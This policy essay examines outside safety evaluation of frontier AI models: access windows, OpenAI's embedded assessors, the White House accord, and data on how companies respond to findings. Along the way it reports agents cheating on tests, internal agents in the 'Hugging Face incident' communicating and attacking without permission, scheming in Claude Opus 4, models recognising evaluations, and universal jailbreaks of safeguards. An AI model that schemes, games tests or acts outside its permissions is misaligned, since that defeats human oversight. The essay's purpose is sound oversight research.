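The Hugging Face incident came seven weeks after METR published. It differed from the event METR had described, because OpenAI had started the agents itself. But METR had reported that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, sometimes elaborately, and Wiblin thought this was the main reason a model might start a rogue deployment. OpenAI therefore had at least that much warning of the general danger. Engineers can do much less with a general warning than with a report of a specific flaw, and it is unclear whether OpenAI changed anything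 because of it.

METR planned to repeat the exercise every six months with any willing companies. Unlike testing at launch, a regular schedule covers models that a company never releases, such as Anthropic's Model 2, and a company cannot shorten the assessment by finishing a model late. It also lets evaluators study monitoring and security, which change less from one model to the next.

The main drawback is the gap between assessments. Suppose staff started using a new model on 1 April 2026, just after the first assessment period. If the periods were exactly six months apart, the next would be August and September, and if METR again took seven weeks to publish, the report would appear in mid-November. The public would have waited seven and a half months for any outside account of the model's risks. The company would hear sooner, but by then it might have replaced the model. Participation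 is also voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can decline.

Evaluators can narrow the gap by updating part of the assessment between rounds. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had OpenAI revise its answers to the main questions in the Frontier Risk Report's questionnaire. METR could then spend its time on what had changed since the spring.

### The September pledges and the White House accord

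In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators and give them access like its own employees have. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed these commitments but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if "their findings carry little weight in actual decisions".

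On 22 September, OpenAI gave more detail about what it wants outsiders to assess, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). They would examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is adequately managing the risks of an activity. The assessments would cover training and internal use as well as release, and one of the questions is whether training rewards deception. Assessors would also test safeguards against jailbreaks and see how agents behave under realistic conditions.

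OpenAI's principles also give developers time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, and let developers request redactions. Security researchers have long worked this way, because publishing an unrepaired flaw can help attackers. But the delay applies only to publication, and staff may keep using the model with the flaw in the meantime.

A week later, on 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The accord is voluntary, like Executive Order 14409. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police'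 AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The accord's text leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law.

The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the six companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

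| What each company will do | Due by |
| --- | --- |
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over model safety | End of December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

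The order is slightly odd, because a company could hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to check. That might help if the auditor can comment on drafts, but the auditor could also have little to do that month. More importantly, as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline. A company could hire one on 31 December and release several models before receiving the first result.

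These auditors would also do a different job from METR or Apollo. They would check whether a company's controls work, which could include its controls on internal use, but they might not test whether a particular model is inclined to deceive people.

### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Depending on their task, assessors may see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible.

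| Assessor | Time at OpenAI | Subject | Main restriction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine their developers | Conversations with staff need approval, and so does publishing what staff say |
| METR | No public figure | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | Must work within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
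| Goodfire | No public figure | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's assignment follows closely from a proposal it had published six weeks earlier. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence:

- Training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers.
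- Strong tests found no inclination to do so.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- The company would detect any reasoning that led to it.

A launch test mostly addresses the claim about strong tests. To check the other claims, evaluators need training records, logs of internal use and details of the monitoring. OpenAI agreed to provide at least some of this. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the work as covering training, evaluations and internal deployment "with scoped rules of access".

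METR will study OpenAI's largest RL run to date, looking for misaligned behaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints and read monitoring records, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. These terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also include a preliminary agreement for METR to test OpenAI's monitoring again. OpenAI calls the run its largest "to date", so at least part of the training had probably already happened. METR's findings might therefore come too late for the early stages, but could still affect later training and the model's internal use. It is unclear whether this is the run OpenAI put on hold in August.

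Goodfire's role is closer to ordinary contract work, as Mowshowitz points out, because its findings go first to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Goodfire is therefore less useful as an independent check, but it is perhaps the most likely of the four to change something quickly, since an engineer who learns about a problem during a training run can act on it the same day.

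Apollo's publication rules are better than those METR accepted for GPT-5, which let OpenAI block any conclusion that relied on non-public information. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

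Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similar rights, but Transluce's staff cannot publish results about internal-only models. They will have access to at least one. If the most worrying behaviour appears in an internal-only model, the public may hear nothing about it until OpenAI releases the model, if it ever does.

Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can raise disputes with the committee directly. This may be the most valuable part of the agreement, because it gets findings to people who can overrule the executives.

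### Whether OpenAI has to wait

The published terms do not require OpenAI to wait for findings before it continues training, expands internal use or releases a model. They cover access, staff selection, disputes and publication, including when the assessors may publish.

OpenAI released Astra 56 days after the general release of GPT-5.6 Sol. At that pace, it could release two more models during Apollo's four months. An embedded evaluator's findings don't have to come late, since Apollo can presumably report a serious problem as soon as it finds one, as the Hugging Face investigators did with their private reports. But if Apollo discovered in the sixth week that training rewarded subversion, OpenAI would be free to finish the training and launch the model while they discussed the evidence.

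There are reasonable objections to making a company wait. Holding every release for four months would be expensive, and the assessors might find nothing. A broad power to delay releases would also put pressure on the assessors, because each extra day of checking would come at a visible cost to the company. The assessments are also pilots, and their methods may fail. OpenAI could make a much smaller commitment, such as answering any serious finding in writing before it next expands access to the model. This would burden the company very little when the assessors found nothing serious.

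OpenAI has presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, and the agreements would satisfy the accord's wording on outside auditors if the assessors count as such. But he notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's much stronger pledge of 12 September.

### What the critics want

Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is doing this at all, since nobody forced it to, and thinks it chose credible partners. But he complains that the agreements fall short of the access Altman promised. Transluce likewise calls its own pilot "not comparable" to employee-level access.

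Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that OpenAI's four assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two seem really able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation.

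This restriction probably does more harm than a missing dataset. Von Arx wants interviews because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators have overlooked. An employee with a serious worry about a model may be reluctant to share it if the company will know about the conversation. The month before, OpenAI had fired three employees who worked on safety, which may have made others more cautious.

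One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face incident. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. His dismissal may affect his view, but few people know more about how outside investigators work inside OpenAI.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for the safety claims that matter most. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and request formal statements about things they learn informally.

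Limiting what outside evaluators can read and study has some merit. Six visiting evaluators who could read every message at an AI company would be a serious security risk, and most of what they read would be irrelevant. A narrow question is also easier to answer. METR, for example, kept its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 manageable by leaving out alignment.

But OpenAI chose the questions, and the problem may lie outside them. The Hugging Face investigators had to return twice to get data whose importance nobody had fully appreciated at the start. Transluce can likewise request more access during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

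Apollo became more critical as the pilot got under way. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might leave it unable to reach a definitive result.

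Apollo faced a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.6 and declined to give a formal assessment because it had too little time. Four months should remove most of the time pressure, but it won't give evaluators access to records they aren't shown. Apollo can at least publish what it was unable to assess, so that readers don't mistake a missing result for a reassuring one.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

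On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model internally for capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more capable. The company also postponed its next big pretraining run until at least January 2027.

Waiting before using a new model internally gives someone a chance to check it for problems before it starts speeding up AI research. One of METR's autumn reviews was about this kind of speedup.

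Two weeks is short, though, for an outside evaluation. METR had two weeks (ten business days) with Opus 5.5 and called the result preliminary. If METR started a similar evaluation on the first day of the wait, it would finish on the last, leaving no time to fix any problems it found. A check of the monitoring or a quick search for obvious misbehaviour would fit more easily. It is unclear whether outside evaluators will have the model during those two weeks, or whether a bad result would extend the wait. The commitment also covers only capabilities research, so staff could presumably use a new model for other work from the first day.

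## What the cases and the wider record show about timing

Anthropic's 14-day wait is a self-imposed delay. Outside findings in 2025 and 2026 led companies to patch filters, correct settings and rewrite documents, but none clearly changed a launch date.

| Case and evaluator | Version tested | Access | Lead time | Finding | Documented change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4, Apollo | Early checkpoint | Not public | Probably 23 days or less | Frequent scheming | More safety training, though Anthropic already knew of the fault |
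| ChatGPT Agent, AISI | o3, then early versions of the agent | From 7 to 11 weeks before launch | Several weeks for the first round | Seven universal jailbreaks | All seven patched by launch |
| ChatGPT Agent, CAISI | Released product | Early access, then after launch | None; probably up to two weeks late | Two security flaws | Both fixed within one business day |
| gpt-oss, METR and others | Draft method and a trial run on o4-mini | Documents and an hour of questions | Not public | 22 recommendations | 11 adopted |
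| GPT-5, METR | Pre-release checkpoints | From 28 days before launch | 6 days | Catastrophic risk unlikely | None needed |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo | Two checkpoints | Fewer than 8 working days | No formal finding | Model often recognised the tests | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6, METR | Sabotage risk report | 14 days | None; 20 days late | Risk very low, with two major objections | Report revised, both objections still open |
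| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AISI | Version already public | After release | None | Not public | None public |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR | Final checkpoint | Not public | At least 13 days before general release | Time horizon of 11 to over 270 hours | None public |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI | Safeguards, in several rounds | Not public | Not public | Universal jailbreaks in every round | Reported jailbreaks blocked |
| Anthropic's monitoring, METR | Monitoring of internal agents | Three weeks | No launch involved | Several gaps | One gap fixed within a day |
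| Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood | Records of OpenAI's internal agents | Six days on site, plus later visits | At least 29 and 19 days before GPT-6 Astra | Agents communicated and attacked without permission | Monitoring tightened; outside contribution unclear |

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly changed things around the model. Among these cases, only Claude Opus 4 was itself changed after an outside finding, and Anthropic would very likely have made that change anyway. Companies could still respond quickly to a late finding, as happened with the two flaws CAISI found.

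These cases have unusually good public records, and companies are more likely to describe findings they acted on than findings they ignored. So the table probably makes companies look more responsive than they are.

### Access windows for other releases

The compilation of access dates by miclchen covers several other releases.

| Release | Evaluator | Published period | Time left before launch |
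| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruitment began about seven months before launch | Not public |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside testing groups | "A number of weeks" | Not public |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Red-teamers | Early March to late June 2024 | Testing went on about six weeks after launch |
| o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | METR | 28 August to 9 September | 3 days |
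| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days with an earlier checkpoint | Almost none |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | Not public |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 4 to 14 November | 4 or 5 days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April, two checkpoints | At most three weeks |

METR's access rose from about a week with o1-preview and GPT-4.5 to four weeks with GPT-5, then fell to roughly two with Codex-Max and Claude Opus 5.5. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers complained of getting days where they used to get weeks. Their complaint fits the period since GPT-5, but too few dates are public to confirm it.

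The compilation includes a release only if somebody published a duration, and for many releases nobody did. It is hard to know which way this biases the compilation, because a developer may advertise a generous window, but an evaluator who had three days also has a reason to mention it. For *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Reuel and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 and found that only seven specified the evaluators' resources, such as their level of access, computing power and time. Only two of the 21 governance frameworks they studied called for this information. Some of the ten experts they interviewed said that evaluation dates often conflict with commercial pressure to release quickly, and several wanted standard time frames agreed in advance.

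Even the published dates can be slightly wrong. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* dates its Codex-Max evaluation 19 November, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) is dated 18 November. METR had sent its preliminary results on Friday 14 November, so OpenAI had one full working day before it published the card. METR's list has no evaluation done in partnership with a developer between Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, a seven-month gap in which OpenAI released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

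The number of days an evaluator has access can also overstate how much testing they can do. According to Axios, researchers often share with other testers a single access point that limits how many requests they can send, so they quickly reach the limit and cannot run large evaluations before launch. Two evaluators with ten days each could therefore do very different amounts of testing.

### Lead time and repair time in three cases

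A repair fits before launch if the lead time, *L*, is at least as long as the repair time, *R*. AISI's work on ChatGPT Agent met this condition comfortably. If its four rounds were equally long and filled the 49 to 77 days before launch, each took 12 to 19 days, including the attacks and the repairs. OpenAI would have had the first round's findings at least 37 days before launch, and even the last round left time for a patch.

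METR's reassuring results on GPT-5 reached OpenAI with *L* = 6. If the results had been alarming, OpenAI might have had time to retrain an existing filter, but not to add major new safeguards, which took 27 days with Astra.

CAISI's two flaws in ChatGPT Agent are a case where *L* was zero or negative. If a company keeps its launch date, users have a vulnerable product for

*R* − *L*

days after launch. CAISI probably found the flaws within 14 days of the release, and OpenAI needed one business day to fix them, so users were exposed for somewhere between one and about 15 days. Nearly all of a long exposure would have come from the late discovery, and a faster engineering team could hardly have shortened it.

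AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5's protections against hacking after six hours of expert work. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, according to The Decoder, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. OpenAI says other outside testers confirmed that the final version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak they had verified. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the public had to take OpenAI's word for this.

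I think the objection is fair, mainly because a second check would have taken little time. The first attack took six hours, so a delay of a few days would probably have let AISI try again after OpenAI had fixed the configuration. A new jailbreak would have shown that the safeguards could still be bypassed, although failing to find one in that time would not have proved that they worked.

### The Belfer Center's count of company responses

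Cases like these can't show how often companies act on outside findings. Stephen Casper and three colleagues tried to count companies' responses for *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 18 November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in them.

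The researchers then counted a finding as adverse only if it was an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer. It also had to describe something that might be a credible safety hazard under the frontier developers' own public safety frameworks. They classified 211 findings this way, and 179 findings met criteria for significant risk that they had set in advance.

For those 179 findings, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, meaning a concrete mitigation such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the mitigation publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. The researchers found such a response for 25 findings and none for the other 154 (86.0%).

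They also looked for uptake in policy and documented it for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, about 19%, but only one of those cases involved binding action. So governments did not generally step in where companies had failed to respond, at least not with binding rules.

Under the definition, OpenAI's patches for AISI's seven jailbreaks of ChatGPT Agent should count, because the company described them and credited AISI. Anthropic's extra training of Claude Opus 4 is harder to classify, because the company described the repair but did not credit it to Apollo alone. Anthropic's change to its threshold for automated research partly addressed METR's criticism, but it would not count without an explicit credit to METR.

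The definition is strict for good reason. An outsider can check a response that the company has described and attributed, while a general statement that the company takes safety seriously could cover anything. The researchers accordingly conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in a way outsiders can attribute and verify.

They compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend borrowing those industries' formal procedures for access, the company's response, the repair and a later check that the repair worked. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts and the food supply.

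### Private fixes, unpublished findings and timing

The 86% is the share of findings with no public response, and the share that companies ignored could be much lower. A developer may fix a vulnerability without announcing it, to avoid helping attackers or embarrassing itself, or may announce the fix without crediting the evaluator. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 154 findings they fixed quietly. As hypothetical examples, if they had fixed a third, about 51, the total with a response would be 76 of 179, or 42%, and if they had fixed half, it would be 57%.

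Other gaps make companies look better. The study can count only published findings, and some agreements give developers a say in what is published. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its reports on GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex-Max. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses exit clauses, which might persuade more developers to take part but would also let them prevent adverse findings from being published. It recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter, with a guarantee that developers cannot block them. As an example to build on, it cites METR's Frontier Risk Report, which METR could publish without the companies' approval.

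The study's headline figures also combine findings from before and after release, so they can't show how much timing matters. Academics can usually test only models that are already public, which means many of the 449 reports probably came too late to affect the launch of the model they covered. Some of the researchers may never have contacted the company.

Splitting the findings by date would help, but it could mislead if early and late findings concern different kinds of problems. Suppose evaluators report 100 findings before release, 80 about filters and 20 about a model's tendency to deceive. After release they report another 100, 20 about filters and 80 about deception. Companies fix half of the filter problems and 5% of the deception problems, regardless of when they were reported. They would fix 41 of the early findings and 14 of the late ones. Early findings would seem to be about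 three times as effective, although timing had no effect.

A fair test would compare findings similar in kind and severity. Researchers would need to know when each finding reached the company, which version the evaluator had tested, and when the company fixed the problem. The "audit cards" that Staufer and colleagues propose would supply some of this information by recording the scope of the test and the evaluator's access and time. The companies would have to supply the dates of private fixes.

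### Why responses are weak

Lack of time before launch is the most obvious explanation, but it accounts for only some of the cases. It fits Apollo's decision not to assess Claude Opus 4.6, and it partly explains why nobody retested the final safeguards of GPT-5.5. It doesn't explain why a company would fail to act after launch. Anthropic, for example, had about eight months to follow METR's advice on evaluation awareness before it released Fable 5.2.

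The evaluators' lack of power explains the launch dates better. An evaluator who cannot delay a release depends on the company to do so, and AISI's last warning about GPT-5.6 Sol did not persuade OpenAI to extend the preview. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* criticised companies' safety frameworks for sometimes lacking genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* goes further, describing a consistent pattern in which companies seem to set aside commitments that conflict with shipping a model.

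Evaluators' lack of power also helps explain why they get so little time. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily and that evaluators therefore "have to stay on their good side". He thought this led to the short testing windows and limited access. If evaluators could delay a launch, companies would want to give them the model early.

Some results don't point clearly to any action, such as METR's time horizons for Sol and the low rates of deception Apollo found in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that this is partly a limit of the method, because an evaluation can show that a model has at least a certain ability but can't rule out that it can do more.

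More time helps with this only up to a point, since Barnett and Thiergart don't think current methods can overcome the basic limitation. Inconclusive results also explain little in the case of jailbreaks, because a working attack is hard to dispute.

Sometimes the company already knew about the problem or had safeguards in place. Anthropic's staff had seen much of what Apollo reported about Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI was already applying its stronger biological safeguards when SecureBio found that Sol outscored human experts. In such cases, the company may reasonably make no new response. The Belfer Center study could still count such a finding as unanswered if the company already had safeguards in place and didn't credit the evaluator.

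This overlap is partly by design. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm a developer's own evaluations and add to its expertise. Developers also do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal, leaving about 166 by anyone else. Some of the outside evaluators received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate.

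But the overlap can't explain most of the clearest adverse findings in the cases. AISI and CAISI told OpenAI about specific attacks it had not blocked, and OpenAI responded by blocking them. If companies had generally known of such flaws, they would have had little reason to wait for an outsider before fixing them.

The cases suggest that launches go ahead on schedule mainly because outside evaluators lack the power to delay them, and that what gets fixed depends mainly on the kind of problem. An extra month may do little about a model's tendency to deceive, because companies rarely know how to remove it. Earlier access would therefore help most with problems that a company knows how to fix but can't fix in a week, such as a weakness in the design of its safeguards.

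### Whether the prospect of testing changes conduct

Outside testing might work mainly by making companies more careful before the evaluators arrive. Staufer and colleagues write that audits are meant to encourage, among other things, more responsive development practices. If this works, much of the benefit goes unrecorded. When a developer fixes a flaw because it expects AISI to find it, the flaw never becomes an AISI finding, so it appears neither in a system card nor among the Belfer Center's 1,120 findings.

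A simple calculation shows when to expect this. Let *c* be the cost of fixing a flaw early, *p* the chance that an evaluator will find it, and *d* the total cost to the company if that happens, including the repair, any delay and the embarrassment. A company that cares only about these costs will fix the flaw early if

*c* < *p* × *d*.

Suppose a company would lose the equivalent of 10 days of work by fixing a flaw early and 20 by being found out. If a short test has a 40% chance of finding the flaw, the expected loss from leaving it is 8 days, less than the 10 days for an early fix, so the company will take the risk. A longer test with an 80% chance of finding it raises the expected loss to 16 days, so the company will fix the flaw early. It would also do so if the chance stayed at 40% but a power to delay the launch raised the loss from being found out to 30 days, making the expected loss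 12 days.

Evaluators' current position is weak on both counts, because short windows reduce *p* and their lack of power over launches reduces *d*. Letting the developer approve or redact the published report reduces *d* further.

OpenAI and Anthropic did take some early precautions, such as the stricter protections they gave GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. But both companies' internal policies also favored caution, so it is hard to attribute these precautions to outside testing.

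A better comparison would be between areas that outsiders regularly test and areas they don't see. Anthropic has invited outside experts to attack its protections against biological misuse, but it left its bioweapon filters off its contractors' conversations for eleven months. This is consistent with outside attention making a company more careful about the areas outsiders test. But it is only one example, and Anthropic might instead have been more careful with products anyone can buy than with its own contractors' conversations.

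Tests that companies expect can also encourage the wrong kind of preparation. Staufer and colleagues note that companies facing an audit have strong incentives to game it and to influence how it is reported. Keeping tests private and starting evaluations at unpredictable times during training both make this harder. A company that fixes problems only for a launch test also does nothing about the risks of earlier internal use.

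### Which side has to prove its case

Some critics think outside evaluation helps the companies. An adviser to the campaign group ControlAI argues in *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations* that it puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, but disagree about how likely this is and how to prevent it. The adviser thinks that under such uncertainty a company should have to show its work is safe before continuing. Evaluators instead let the company continue until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous.

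Apollo could not assess Claude Opus 4.6, METR could not reliably measure Sol's time horizon, and AISI could not verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards. The companies released all three models anyway, though they also had evidence of their own. If they had needed a positive outside result, they would have had to delay all three releases.

The adviser also believes that no outside evaluation has ever caused a model to be blocked, delayed or restricted before deployment. The limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol and the release OpenAI abandoned in September 2026 may be counterexamples, but it is unclear whether an evaluator's finding led to either.

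One commenter on the article pointed out that laws on AI do exist, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and that evaluators helped to get some of them passed. Another argued that a law requiring outside tests is easier to pass when organisations that can carry them out already exist. The first commenter also compared AI with medicines, where manufacturers had to prove their case before selling a drug only after decades of weaker rules and public outcry over a disaster. On this view, today's evaluators are laying the groundwork for a stricter system.

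That hope is reasonable, but existing laws do not yet put the full burden on developers. According to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026), SB 53 leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies powers to verify their claims. In *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, Stein-Perlman thought companies were unlikely to accept meaningful binding evaluations without regulation, and nothing in the cases since then contradicts this.

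I think where the burden lies depends on the company's rule for handling uncertainty, not on the evaluations themselves. Anthropic protected Claude Opus 4 more strictly because it could not rule out biological misuse. That decision relied on evaluations and put some of the burden on the developer. An evaluator's inconclusive result could have the same effect if the company had promised in advance to treat it as a bad result.

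The critics can reply that evaluations also affect how people feel about the risk. Another commenter worried that telling a non-specialist that a model "can't cause catastrophe Z yet" may leave them too complacent. AISI says it does not aim to designate any system as safe, but a company can still mention AISI's tests at a launch, and many readers will take that as approval. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

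Completely reversing the burden of proof could also stop frontier releases. If Barnett and Thiergart are right that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do, a developer could not prove safety by testing, however early it started, and releases would have to wait until someone found another kind of proof. The ControlAI adviser, who wants a ban on developing superintelligence, would welcome that outcome, but it would be unwelcome to people who think current models pose little risk or who expect large benefits from them.

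A narrower rule could cover claims that outsiders can check. If an evaluator breaks a safeguard before launch and the company says it has fixed the problem, the rule could require the company to let the evaluator attack the final version before release. For GPT-5.5, that would have meant fixing the configuration problem and giving AISI at least another six hours.
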